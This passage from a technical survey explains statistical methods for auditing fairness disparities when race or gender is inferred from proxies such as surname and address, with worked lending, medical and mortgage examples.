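$$|\tilde{r}_a - r_a| \;\le\; (1+\tilde{r}_a)\,\left|\,1-\frac{E[w_a h_1]}{E[\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}\,h_1]}\,\right|$$

The fraction compares the predicted number of group members in C with the true number. The bound requires the total error in predicted membership among people with both C and E to be no larger in absolute value than the total error across C. This is always true if ε and ε′ have the same sign.

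For group M's false negative rate, the probabilities predict 957 members among repayers when there are 800. The bound on the bias is 25.5 points and the actual bias is 9.8, so the bound is loose but perhaps still usable. For the positive predictive value, the bound is 62 points and the actual bias is 3.1. The probabilities overcount M's approved repayers by 188 in the numerator and its approved applicants by 204 in the denominator. These errors nearly cancel in the ratio, but the bound adds them as if they compounded. Wastvedt and colleagues report that the two terms typically have opposite signs for predictive values, and they consider the bound too loose to use for those measures.

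For approval rates, by contrast, the bound can understate the error. The probabilities in the example add up to exactly 2,000 members of M, so the bound is zero, yet M's estimated approval rate is 10.2 points too high. The bound's assumption fails because the errors cancel across all applicants but not among the approved ones. An auditor who adjusts the probabilities to match known group sizes therefore can't use the bound to show that an approval rate is accurate.

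### Osteoporosis risk in Medicare patients

Wastvedt and colleagues applied the sensitivity analysis to a version of SCORE, a tool that helps doctors decide which women should have a bone-density scan. They trained a model on Medicare claims to predict whether a woman would be diagnosed with osteoporosis within six months of a fracture. Its inputs included age, weight, estrogen use, rheumatoid arthritis and earlier fractures. They estimated the model's false positive and false negative rates by race on 100,000 test records, using BISG and a modified BIFSG.

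The study tested five levels of error in the probabilities. Two came from comparing each method's average probabilities with self-reported race in health-insurance enrolment data. The other three assumed that the average probability for each group differed from its true share by 5%, 10% or 20% of that share. For a group that makes up 10% of patients, an error of 20% means an average probability of 8% or 12%. The study excluded Asian American and multiracial patients because it had no accurate osteoporosis rates for these groups, leaving White, Black, Hispanic, and American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

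When errors in the probabilities were unrelated to the model's errors, some differences in false positive rates remained even at high error levels. When the two were perfectly correlated, the intervals widened, and at 20% relative error the intervals for all four groups overlapped, so an auditor could no longer tell which group had the highest false positive rate. At the error level of modified BIFSG, bias was small in both cases.

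The difference follows from the bias formula, in which the effects of ε and ε′ mostly cancel if the two are equal and add up if they have opposite signs. In the lending example, setting both to 1 point would change M's false negative rate by about 0.5 points, while setting one to −1 and the other to +1 would change it by 2.7 points.

Wastvedt and colleagues think uncorrelated errors are likely here, because whether a patient's name is uncommon for their group should be unrelated to bone disease. That argument supports the independence condition, but weighting requires more than independence. In the lending example, labels are unrelated to decisions and outcomes within each true group, and the probabilities are correct on average, but ε and ε′ still have opposite signs because group M's repayers face more rejections than other repayers with the same proxy label. If the osteoporosis model has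 unequal error rates across groups among patients with similar names and addresses, the errors will be correlated in the same way. The reassuring result for modified BIFSG depends on average probabilities being close to the true shares, and that closeness does not rule out correlated errors.

### Surname as an instrument

Instead of the weighting assumption, McCartan and colleagues assume that surname does not help predict the outcome among people who share the same race, place of residence and any other recorded characteristics. Race and place may still affect the outcome. In econometric terms, surname is an instrument for race, meaning a variable that is related to race but has no other connection to the outcome.

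Suppose two surnames are equally common in a tract. Group *b* makes up 80% of the people with the first surname and 20% of those with the second, and the lender approves 34% and 46% of them. Under the surname assumption, each surname gives one equation:

$$0.8\,r_b + 0.2\,r_a = 34\% \qquad\qquad 0.2\,r_b + 0.8\,r_a = 46\%$$

The solution is 30% for group *b* and 50% for group *a*, a gap of 20 points. Weighting the same data gives 36.4% and 43.6%, a gap of 7.2 points. A real place has far more surnames than racial groups, and the extra equations help determine the rates.

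With many surnames, the auditor can estimate the gap by regressing the decision on the probability of belonging to a group. For two groups, this divides the covariance between the probability and the decision by the variance of the probability. The weighted gap is the same covariance divided by the product of the groups' shares. The variance is smaller than that product unless every probability is 0 or 1, so weighting gives the smaller gap. McCartan and colleagues prove that, within a place, the two methods agree only if the probabilities are certain or the weighted gap is zero. The auditor therefore has to decide which method's assumption suits the decision under audit.

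Regression can give impossible results, such as negative approval rates, when few people share a surname in a tract. McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), keeps every rate between 0 and 1. It starts from BISG probabilities and estimates the outcome rate for each race, pooling information across places. It then updates each person's race probabilities using their actual outcome, re-estimates the rates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

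They tested BIRDiE on one million North Carolina voters with self-reported race, using party registration as the outcome. Black voters were more likely than White voters to register as Democrats, by 54.6 percentage points. Here are the estimates of that gap:

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Probability-weighted | 24.1 points |
| Most probable race | 32.5 points |
| BIRDiE, separate rates for each place | 47.9 points |
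| BIRDiE, rates partly pooled across places | 48.5 points |

Locating voters by census block instead of county raised the accuracy of the predicted labels from 76.2% to 79.6% but barely improved the estimates. McCartan and colleagues conclude that good calibration matters more than precision for the probabilities. The large improvement was mainly for Black and White voters, since all the methods did about equally well for Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters.

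BIRDiE can also handle the other fairness criteria. An auditor can treat the four combinations of decision and outcome as one variable with four values, estimate its distribution by race, and calculate any error rate or predictive value from it. Among people of the same race in the same place, surname must be unrelated to the combination of decision and outcome. McCartan and colleagues tried this with party registration and turnout in the 2020 election. Total variation distance, which bounds the error in any probability calculated from the estimated distribution, was 0.051 for BIRDiE, 0.147 for labels and 0.196 for weighting.

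The surname assumption fails if decision-makers discriminate by name. It can also fail because racial categories are broad. Among Asian Americans, for example, the surname Gupta predicts a higher income, so a lender who approves people by income will approve Guptas at a higher rate than other Asian applicants. To check for this, McCartan and colleagues sorted surnames into nine groups by origin and added the groups to the model. The estimated registration rates changed by 1 percentage point on average and by 3.6 points at most. First names are riskier because parents' choices can reflect social class.

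The main evidence for credit is a partly simulated test on 2023 Los Angeles mortgage records in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*. The paper uses a simpler version of the regression and recommends predicting race from surname alone, although this makes the estimates vary more from sample to sample. The typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates fell from 10.6 points with weighting to 2.2 with the regression. Part of that improvement came not from the regression but from starting probabilities that took income into account and so matched the applicants better.

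Surname-only prediction addresses a problem found in earlier simulations by Pace. Regression on BISG probabilities measured the gap accurately when a lender charged a fee based on race, but gave a noticeably biased estimate when the fee depended on neighbourhood income.

### Using the decision to predict the group

A loan decision helps predict an applicant's race if approval rates differ by race. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) uses this information in context-specific proxies, which predict race separately for approved and rejected applicants using a sample of people whose race is known.

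One version, cBISG, adjusts the racial makeup of each census tract. It combines census counts with the sample's counts of people who received a particular decision, then multiplies by the surname probabilities, as BISG does. If the sample has nobody from a tract, it uses only the census counts. The other version, MICSG, trains a standard machine-learning model on BISG probabilities, the decision and other features such as income.

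The group's approval rate then follows from Bayes' rule:

$$r_a = \frac{P(A=a \mid \hat{Y}=1)\,P(\hat{Y}=1)}{P(A=a \mid \hat{Y}=1)\,P(\hat{Y}=1)+P(A=a \mid \hat{Y}=0)\,P(\hat{Y}=0)}$$

The estimate is right if the average predicted probability equals the group's true share among both approved and rejected applicants, a property called mean consistency. In Wastvedt and colleagues' notation, this means ε and ε′ are both zero. In the example population, M makes up 11.8% of approved applicants and 28.5% of rejected ones, but the ordinary probabilities average 15.8% and 24.3%. A proxy with the correct averages would give M's true approval rate of 30%, even if it was often wrong about individuals.

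(Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues restate Chen and colleagues' covariance theorem without its minus sign. Read literally, their version would have weighting exaggerate the gaps that it actually understates.)

In a test on 1.46 million mortgage applications from five eastern states, MICSG estimated approval rates more accurately than the standard method for all four racial groups. The standard method did worst for Black and Hispanic applicants. In a test on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, cBISG estimated party membership by race almost perfectly, while BISG and two of its variants made consistent errors.

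Both tests favored the new methods by giving them a lot of data with known race. The mortgage model learned from 70% of the records, about a million applications, and the voter model learned from half of the sample. An auditor with that much data could compare approval rates by self-reported race directly. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest that a small amount of data would help, collected for instance by asking customers their race after the decision, but these tests don't show how small the sample can be. BIRDiE also uses the outcome to update race probabilities and needs no such sample, but it relies on its surname assumption.

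### The dispute over imputing gender

The dispute over whether auditors should guess people's group at all is sharpest for gender. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that predicting people's gender always restricts their ability to determine it for themselves. They still defend it for measuring disparities between groups, if the audit brings a benefit that no other reasonable method could achieve.

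Some critics reject even this use. Keyes argued in 2018 that a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent is "a contradiction in terms". Gautam and colleagues (2024) consider it unacceptable to infer the gender of real people from their names. Critics also object that prediction misgenders people, reinforces stereotypes about how men and women look or what they are called, and usually leaves nonbinary people out. Even predicting gender correctly means treating it as something others can read from a name or face.

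Dong and Wang accept these objections but say that some measurements are still valid. A recruiter who discriminates while reading a CV reacts to the gender that the name suggests, which may differ from the applicant's own. An audit of such discrimination should therefore treat perceived gender as the true group and check the proxy against recruiters' perceptions. They also recommend using continuous scores instead of labels and reporting only group totals. Imputation isn't justified if the data can feasibly be linked to self-reported records.

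They apply these standards unevenly, for good reason. Predicting the apparent gender of people in AI-generated images can't misgender a real person, though it still reinforces stereotypes. Studies of screen time in films classify real actors, often from their faces alone, ignoring voice, dialogue and other cues that audiences use.

Reporting only totals doesn't fully answer the critics. The auditor still creates a prediction for each person, and someone could reuse the file for another purpose. Dong and Wang note that people could also use BISG to target advertising at individuals. And if the probabilities for "man" and "woman" add up to one, the weighted estimator divides every nonbinary person between those two groups, so the audit has no estimate for nonbinary people. Dong and Wang accordingly argue that imputation can measure discrimination against women and femininity, but that measuring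 discrimination against trans and nonbinary people requires other methods.

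## Recovering true-group rates from known error rates

An auditor who knows how often the proxy mislabels members of each group can recover the true-group rates without learning anyone's true group. For two groups, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. However, a small mistake in the error rates can cause a large mistake in the recovered rates.

### Inverting the label-error matrix

Take any set of applicants, such as those the lender approved. Write m and n for the numbers who belong to groups M and N, and m̃ and ñ for the numbers labelled M and N. In the example population, the proxy labels 75% of group M and 5% of group N as M, so

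$$\begin{pmatrix}\tilde m\\ \tilde n\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.05\\ 0.25 & 0.95\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}m\\ n\end{pmatrix}$$

The square array is the label-error matrix, with one column for each true group. Multiplying both sides by its inverse gives

$$m=\frac{0.95\,\tilde m-0.05\,\tilde n}{0.70} \qquad\qquad n=\frac{0.75\,\tilde n-0.25\,\tilde m}{0.70}$$

The 0.70 is the matrix's determinant. With two groups, it equals *s* − *f*, where *s* is the share of group M labelled M and *f* is the share of group N labelled M.

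Recovering a false discovery rate takes three steps:

1. For each proxy group, count the people in C, and the people in both E and C. The lender approved 674 people labelled M and 4,406 labelled N, of whom 122 and 638 defaulted.
2. Multiply each pair of counts by the inverse matrix.
3. Divide the corrected count for E and C by the corrected count for C.

For group M, the second step gives

$$\text{approved: } \frac{0.95\times 674-0.05\times 4{,}406}{0.70}=600 \qquad \text{false positives: } \frac{0.95\times 122-0.05\times 638}{0.70}=120$$

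The false discovery rate is 120/600, or 20%, which is the true value. The same steps give 640/4,480, or 14.3%, for group N.

The auditor has to correct the counts before dividing them to get rates. Applying the inverse matrix directly to the proxy groups' rates of 18.1% and 14.5% would give 23.5% and 9.1%, a gap of 14.5 points when the true gap is 5.7. The matrix describes how people in each true group are classified into proxy groups, so it applies to counts, whereas each proxy group's rate is an average of the true groups' rates, weighted by the mixing weights.

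The only error rate that affects group M's recovered rate is *f*, the error rate for group N. The expression 0.95m̃ − 0.05ñ removes the members of N and leaves 0.70 times the number of members of M, and the 0.70 cancels in the division. An auditor who mainly wants M's rate should therefore focus on measuring how often the proxy mislabels members of N. This holds only if the proxy's error rates are the same in both counts.

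### Which error rates to use

Each count needs the label error rates of the people in that count. If the errors vary by outcome or decision, one criterion may need two matrices:

| Criterion | Error rates for the denominator | Error rates for the numerator |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | Approved |
| Equal accuracy | Everyone | Correctly decided |
| Equalized odds, true positive half | Repayers | Approved repayers |
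| Equalized odds, false positive half | Defaulters | Approved defaulters |
| False discovery rate parity | Approved | Approved defaulters |
| False omission rate parity | Rejected | Rejected applicants who would repay |

Under a criterion's independence condition, the two sets of rates in its row are equal, so one matrix is enough. An auditor who knows both sets does not need the condition.

Using the wrong matrix can do more harm than leaving the data alone. In the earlier variant where the proxy and the model both use addresses, the proxy labels 75% of all members of M correctly but only 50% of those the lender approves. The lender approves 524 people labelled M and 4,556 labelled N. Correcting with the overall rates gives approval rates of 19.3% for M and 58.7% for N, a gap of 39.4 points. The true gap is 26 points and the uncorrected gap was 28.7. With the right rate for approved members,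 the determinant is 0.45 and the count comes out correctly:

$$\frac{0.95\times 524-0.05\times 4{,}556}{0.45}=600$$

### Misjudged error rates

Return to the original example and suppose the auditor believes that the proxy labels 8% of group N as M, when the truth is 5%. The recovered approval rate for M is then

$$\frac{0.92\times 674-0.08\times 4{,}406}{0.92\times 1{,}900-0.08\times 8{,}100}=\frac{267.6}{1{,}100}=24.3\%$$

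Group M's true rate is 30%. Group N's recovered rate is still 56%, so the gap grows from 26 points to 31.7. The same mistake raises M's recovered false discovery rate from 20% to 22.9%.

An auditor can use the corrected counts to partly check the error rates. With the wrong rate, the counts imply that group M has 1,642 applicants instead of 2,000, and an auditor who knows the group's size from another source would notice. If M were only 5% of applicants, the mistake would be obvious because the calculation would give a negative number of approvals for M (−88, among 75 applicants).

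Borrowing error rates from another study can easily produce errors of this size. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied BISG to a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters and assigned people to a group when their probability of belonging to it exceeded 50%. Of those labelled Black, 47% were White. In Xin and colleagues' BIFSG study of voters in the same state, the figure was 22%. The two studies used different methods and samples, and Imana and colleagues advise auditors to measure error rates on the audience they will audit.

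Their own correction starts from group composition instead of label error rates. An advertising platform tells an outside auditor only how many people in each target list saw an ad, so they solve for the delivery rate and racial skew that would produce those totals, then calculate the composition of the people reached. In simulations, the correction detected skews that the uncorrected counts missed when the sample or the skew was small. The simulated platform responded only to true race, so the independence condition held by design.

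### Sampling error when the matrix is nearly singular

A matrix is singular if it has no inverse. With two groups, this happens when *s* equals *f*, in which case the label gives no information about the group. When *s* and *f* are nearly equal, the inverse exists, but using it means dividing the difference between two similar numbers by another small number, which magnifies chance variation in the counts.

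The table shows the effect on group M's recovered approval rate in a random sample of 10,000 applicants like those in the example. With true labels, the standard error would be 1.0 points. The last column gives the recovered rate when the auditor overestimates *f* by one percentage point.

| M labelled M (*s*) | N labelled M (*f*) | *s* − *f* | Standard error | Recovered rate if *f* is 1 point too high (truth: 30%) |
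|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 0.70 | 1.4 points | 28.4% |
| 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 3.0 points | 27.0% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 6.4 points | 23.1% |
| 45% | 35% | 0.10 | 13.0 points | 9.2% |

Halving *s* − *f* roughly doubles the standard error, so keeping the same precision takes about four times as many records. More records do not reduce the bias in the last column, which comes from using a wrong value of *f*.

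With more groups, a proxy may support some comparisons but not others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) audits income differences in the Adult census data using only a proxy for the protected attribute, adjusting for age, education and sex. After this adjustment, the proxy's remaining variation was about 31 times larger for the best-measured combination of groups than for the worst. The estimated disparity for the best-measured combination was 0.034, with a standard error of 0.017, close to the 0.028 found with true labels.

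### Denoised constraints

*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* builds the inversion into training. The bank, or whoever trains the model, supplies the label-error matrix. For each candidate model *h*, the method recovers every group's rate by the steps above:

$$\Gamma_a(h)=\frac{\text{corrected count of E and C in group } a}{\text{corrected count of C in group } a}$$

It then looks for the most accurate model that meets the denoised constraint

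$$\min_a \Gamma_a(h)\;\ge\;(\tau-\delta)\,\max_a \Gamma_a(h)$$

Here τ is the target ratio, such as 0.8 for the four-fifths rule, and δ is a small allowance for sampling error. A second constraint keeps the corrected numerators above a minimum set by a parameter λ. This excludes models that select so few members of a group that the estimate would mostly reflect chance. Because the method doesn't require a set tolerance for the observed gap, it can handle false discovery rates and other linear-fractional metrics, as well as more than two groups.

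The main theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the trained model fits the data at least as well as the best truly fair model and has a true ratio of at least τ − 3δ. The amount of data required grows with 1/(*s* − *f*)², as in the table above. The constants are so large that the theorem is useful only as a guide to scaling. With δ = 0.05 and the settings used for COMPAS, the guarantee requires hundreds of billions of records, and COMPAS has 6,172. For Adult, the experiments set λ to zero, which the theorem does not cover.

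If the assumed error rates are off by at most ζ, the guaranteed ratio drops by an amount proportional to ζ. The factor multiplying ζ becomes large when a group is small or the matrix is nearly singular.

In the experiments, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in one group and 10% in the other, and gave every noise-tolerant method the correct rates. Each cell below shows the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, averaged over 50 runs, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

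| Method | Adult, sex | Adult, race | COMPAS, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.31 (80%) | 0.68 (80%) | 0.78 (67%) |
| Constraint on the noisy labels, uncorrected | 0.68 (76%) | 0.69 (76%) | 0.79 (67%) |
| Tightened tolerance of Lamy and colleagues, loosest setting | 0.69 (78%) | 0.70 (80%) | 0.85 (64%) |
| Denoised constraints, τ = 0.9 | 0.85 (76%) | 0.88 (76%) | 0.86 (63%) |

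Of these four, the denoised constraints gave the highest ratio in each column. The strictest setting of Lamy and colleagues' method gave even higher ratios, 0.98 or 0.99 in all three columns, but its accuracy fell to 35%, 37% and 55%. That method cannot handle COMPAS with three racial groups. On that data, the denoised constraints raised the lowest group's ratio from 0.66 to 0.91, while accuracy fell from 67% to 55%.

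Only 24% of people in Adult have high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be 76% accurate. The loss of accuracy that the paper calls small eliminated the model's entire advantage over that trivial rule.

The second is that the researchers measured the ratios on noisy test labels, which pulls the ratios toward one. About a third of the people in Adult are women, and the models did not use the group label, so the earlier formula for observed ratios applies. An observed ratio of 0.31 therefore corresponds to a true ratio of roughly 0.06, and 0.85 to roughly 0.77. The improvement is real and large, but the model probably falls short of both its target of 0.9 and the four-fifths rule.

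For false discovery rates, the denoised constraints reached ratios of 0.87 for sex and 0.89 for race on Adult, compared with 0.55 and 0.76 for the best competing methods. On COMPAS, they reached 0.79 for race, compared with 0.73 for the best competing method, but their 0.77 for sex was below the 0.83 of Lamy and colleagues' method. None of the competing methods was trained for false discovery rates, which makes the close results on COMPAS less favorable to the denoised constraints.

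Soft group assignment, one of the rival methods, was a weak baseline. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023) benchmarked 14 classifiers on four data sets and found soft group assignment unstable on three of them, even with correct labels. The benchmark did not include the denoised constraints.

### Estimating the error rates from three proxies

All of this assumes that someone knows the error rates. Zhu and colleagues try to estimate them without any true labels.

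They first split the possible error of an uncorrected audit into two parts. For a model with K possible decisions, the error in the measured disparity is at most

$$\frac{2}{K}\sum_{k}\left(\bar h_k\,V_k+\delta_k\,G_k\right)$$

For decision *k*, h̄ₖ is the average of the groups' rates and δₖ is the largest distance between any group's rate and that average. Gₖ measures the proxy's inaccuracy and is zero for perfect labels. Vₖ measures how far label error rates among people with decision *k* differ from the overall error rates, and is zero under the independence condition. If the groups have equal rates, δₖ is zero, so only a violation of independence can make a disparity appear.

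Their closed-form correction is

$$H_k=(T_k^{\top}\Lambda_p)^{-1}\,\Lambda_{\tilde p}\,\tilde H_k$$

H̃ₖ and Hₖ list the proxy groups' and the true groups' rates for decision *k*. Read from right to left, the formula multiplies the proxy rates by the proxy groups' sizes to get counts, corrects the errors in the group labels with the same inversion as before, and divides by the true groups' sizes. Tₖ holds the error rates among people with decision *k*, so the correction is exact even when errors depend on the decision.

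To estimate those rates, Zhu and colleagues compare the labels from three proxies. Suppose a fraction *p* of applicants belongs to group M, and that the three proxies have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently within each true group. Then the chances that one, two or all three of them give the label M are

$$x_1=ps+(1-p)f \qquad x_2=ps^2+(1-p)f^2 \qquad x_3=ps^3+(1-p)f^3$$

Here x₁ refers to one given proxy and x₂ to a given pair. The auditor can count all three frequencies, which leaves three equations for the three unknowns. Two proxies would supply only two equations. For three copies of the example proxy with independent errors, the frequencies are 19%, 11.45% and 8.45%, and the solution is *p* = 20%, *s* = 75% and *f* = 5%. (Swapping the names of the groups also solves the equations, so the auditor must assume that the proxies are better than chance.)

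Proxies that use similar information are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Every method that uses surnames will misclassify a member of M whose surname is typical of N. The table shows how the example changes if all three proxies always give the same answer for some fraction of people, while each proxy's own error rates stay at 25% and 5%.

| People for whom the proxies copy one another | Estimated *s* | Estimated *f* | Corrected approval gap |
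|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 5.0% | 26.0 points |
| 20% | 82% | 4.2% | 24.3 points |
| 50% | 90% | 2.8% | 22.0 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 18.9 points |

The method treats agreement between the proxies as a sign of accuracy, so when they make the same mistakes, it overestimates their accuracy and corrects too little. In the last row, the correction is zero, which leaves the uncorrected gap.

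Zhu and colleagues suggest a chi-squared test on the proxies' predictions as a rough check of independence. An ordinary test would not show whether the proxies' mistakes are independent, because any two useful proxies agree more often than chance by tracking the same groups. Even with independent mistakes, two of the example proxies both label 11.45% of people M, against 3.6% if their labels were unrelated. The test has to be run within each true group, which requires true labels. Among members of M, two independent proxies would both miss 6.25% of people, but if one copied the other's label for 20% of people, that would rise to 10%.

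The assumption is harder to defend in their COMPAS experiment, because all three proxies predict race from names. In their opening example from this data set, the proxy disparities were 0.02 and the true ones were above 0.10. Their detailed results are less extreme, with true gaps in demographic parity of 20 to 26 points and proxy gaps of 12 to 15 across seven models. The next table gives the error of each estimate as a percentage of the true gap, from the best model to the worst.

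| Estimate | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy labels, uncorrected | 41–51% | 49–60% |
| Probability-weighted | 58–67% | 62–71% |
| Corrected, one matrix for everyone | 11–31% | 6–29% |
| Corrected, separate matrices | 15–45% | 24–64% |

The correction with one matrix clearly helped, although the proxies were only 69% accurate on average. Every corrected gap was still smaller than the true one, as expected when proxies share mistakes. Separate matrices did worse for every model here, although in theory they should do better because they allow error rates to depend on the decision. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the method's requirements, including independence between proxies, may not hold within the smaller subsets. Separate matrices usually did better on CelebA, a set of face photographs where the researchers added random label errors to meet the independence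 requirement.

Zhu and colleagues prefer weak proxies because these reveal less about individuals, and they show that an auditor can flip 40% of the predicted labels to protect privacy. Flipping that many multiplies *s* − *f* by 0.2, so the auditor would need roughly 25 times as many records to get the same precision.

### A small sample of true labels

Asking a random sample of applicants for their group avoids the need for three independent proxies. Suppose the auditor of the example lender learns the true group of 500 of the 10,000 applicants, about 100 of them from group M. There are at least three ways to use the answers:

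| Use of the 500 true labels | Needs errors unrelated to decisions? | Standard error of the approval gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compare approval rates among the 500 | No | 5.2 points |
| Estimate M's share of each combination of label and decision, and apply the shares to all 10,000 | No | 3.9 points |
| Estimate one label-error matrix and invert it | Yes | 2.4 points |

The matrix method uses the sample most efficiently, but in the address-based variant it would give a precise estimate of the wrong number, 39.4 points. The second method is safer if an auditor suspects that errors depend on decisions. All three methods assume that the 500 are representative, which may not hold if they come from a voluntary survey.

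A sample can also support the more modest conclusion that the true gap lies between the probability-weighted estimate and the regression estimate. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) uses a sample to check this. The true gap lies between the two estimates if, among people with the same predicted probability, group A has a higher rate than group B and, within each group, people with a higher predicted probability of belonging to A also have a higher rate.

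Elzayn and colleagues tested this on models that predict voter turnout in six southern states, with 150,000 records per state and true race for 1,500 of them. The range contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, for all three criteria in every state, and it almost always showed which group had the higher rate. In a training experiment on the Florida data, they met their fairness target in all 12 settings, compared with none when training on the 1,500 labelled records alone.

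For photographs, *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) replaces the sample with a pre-trained model that matches images to text. The model compares each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a [group name]" and flags labels that look wrong. This needs no new data, but the model is another proxy, and its mistakes may coincide with the labels' errors.

Other recent work combines a few true labels with many predictions when the outcome, rather than the group, is missing. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) tests its method with as few as 100 labelled records and 20,000 unlabelled ones. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) studies which records to label, and compares a breast cancer subtype between African American and White women. Its image classifier was about 80% accurate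 and missed many cases, but the predictions still substantially increased the effective sample size. However, choosing records to label in proportion to the classifier's uncertainty gave hardly any gain over using the human labels alone. Awasthi and colleagues had avoided many lookups of true sex by checking the people about whom their proxy was least certain, but the cancer result suggests that this approach will not work with every classifier.

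## What an audit can conclude when error rates are unknown

To correct a measured gap, an auditor needs to know how the proxy's errors relate to decisions and outcomes. Often the data show only the overall makeup of each proxy group, for example that 70% of the people in some neighbourhood belong to group *a*. Many true gaps are consistent with that information, and more records of the same kind would not rule any of them out. The auditor can work out the smallest and largest of these gaps and report the range between them, which econometricians call partial identification.

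### Two data sets that cannot be joined

Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor with two data sets. The main one has the decision about each person, their outcome and proxy variables Z, such as surname and address, but not their race. The auxiliary one, such as a census, has Z and race but no decisions. Both describe the same population, but nothing links a person in one to the same person in the other.

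Chen and colleagues' town of two neighbourhoods shows what is missing. Under the policy that favours group *b*, the lender's file shows 73 approvals among the 100 people in the high-income neighbourhood and 27 among the 100 in the low-income one. The census shows that 70 people in the first and 30 in the second belong to group *a*. Write *x* for the number of approved members of *a* in the high-income neighbourhood:

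| High-income neighbourhood | Group *a* | Group *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | x | 73 − x | 73 |
| Rejected | 70 − x | x − 43 | 27 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two data sets give every total but not *x*. Since no cell can be negative, *x* lies between 43 and 70. By the same reasoning, the corresponding number for the low-income neighbourhood lies between 0 and 27.

Across the town, the lender therefore approves between 43 and 97 of the 100 members of *a*, and the remaining approvals, between 57 and 3, go to group *b*. The gap in approval rates could be anything from 14 points in favour of *b* to 94 points in favour of *a*. The true gap is 10 points in favour of *a*, but an auditor can't tell from these data which group has the higher rate.

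The limits on *x* are a case of the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities. If two events have probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both happen is at least max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and at most min(*p*, *q*). Applying this at each value of Z, averaging over the population and dividing by the group's size gives

$$\frac{E\big[\max(0,\;P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z)+P(A=a \mid Z)-1)\big]}{P(A=a)} \;\le\; r_a \;\le\; \frac{E\big[\min(P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z),\;P(A=a \mid Z))\big]}{P(A=a)}$$

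With two groups, the highest possible rate for one occurs with the lowest possible rate for the other, because an approval that doesn't go to *a* goes to *b*. The largest gap is therefore the upper limit for *a* minus the lower limit for *b*, and the smallest is the lower limit for *a* minus the upper limit for *b*. Kallus and colleagues prove that this range is as narrow as the data allow, since it contains exactly the gaps that fit both data sets.

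The range shrinks to a single value only if, for almost everyone, Z determines either the group or the decision. Under the town's income-only policy, the lender approves everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, so *x* must be 70 and the gap must be 40 points. A proxy that comes close to meeting this condition can still show which group has the higher approval rate. If 95% of the people in each neighbourhood belonged to its majority group, the same approval counts would give a range of 36 to 56 points.

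Probability weighting produces a single estimate, 18.4 points, by setting *x* to 70% of the 73 approvals, or 51.1. The data do not favour this value over any other between 43 and 70.

### When the denominator is also unknown

For approval rates, the census supplies the denominator, which is the group's size. For true positive rates, the denominator is the number of repayers in each group, which neither data set contains. Suppose that the lender's file for the town also records repayment, with these invented counts:

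| Neighbourhood | Approved, repays | Approved, defaults | Rejected, would repay | Rejected, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 65 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Low income | 22 | 5 | 18 | 55 |

Group *a*'s true positive rate is highest when the group has as many approved repayers and as few rejected repayers as possible. All 87 approved repayers could belong to *a* and all 25 rejected repayers to *b*, in which case the rate would be 100% for *a* and 0% for *b*.

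At the other extreme, all 25 rejected repayers belong to *a*. At least 35 approved repayers must also belong to *a*, because the high-income neighbourhood has 65 approved repayers and only 30 members of *b*. With exactly 35, the rates are 35/60, or 58%, for *a* and 100% for *b*. The gap therefore lies between −42 and +100 points.

Kallus and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the exact range for true positive and true negative rates. It also works for predictive values after exchanging Y and Ŷ. Their denominator is the number of approvals or rejections each group receives, which is again unknown. Equal accuracy is simpler, since its denominator is the whole group and the first formula applies with "decided correctly" in place of "approved". For the town, the ranges are:

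| Criterion | Denominator known? | Possible gap (*a* minus *b*), in points |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes | −14 to +94 |
| Equal accuracy | Yes | −38 to +38 |
| Equalized odds, true positive half | No | −42 to +100 |
| Equalized odds, false positive half | No | −34 to +100 |
| False discovery rate parity | No | −100 to +27 |
| False omission rate parity | No | −50 to +100 |

With three or more groups, the gaps between pairs of groups constrain one another, so a separate range for each pair would leave out information. Kallus and colleagues instead compute the region of gaps that can occur together. For approval rates, this computation is a linear program. For true positive rates, they have to solve many linear programs, one for each set of denominators on a grid.

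### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tried the method on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, limited to White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000. They used a random sample of 14,903 applications, with race hidden, as the lender's file and the full records as the auxiliary data. The proxy for race was the applicant's county, income or both.

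Comparing each racial group with the other two combined gave wide ranges for the gap in approval rates. Every range included both the true gap and zero. Sampling error added little to the width. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the range.

They then assumed that the racial mix among applicants with the same decision changes only gradually as income rises (a smoothness assumption). The two data sets can't confirm this, but they can show that a proposed limit on the rate of change is too strict. Under the strictest limit the data allowed, the approval rate for White applicants was either higher than the rate for Black applicants or about the same. The size of that gap remained unclear, as did the direction of the gap between White and Asian applicants.

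(The public records have no names, so the test doesn't show how narrow the range would be with BISG.)

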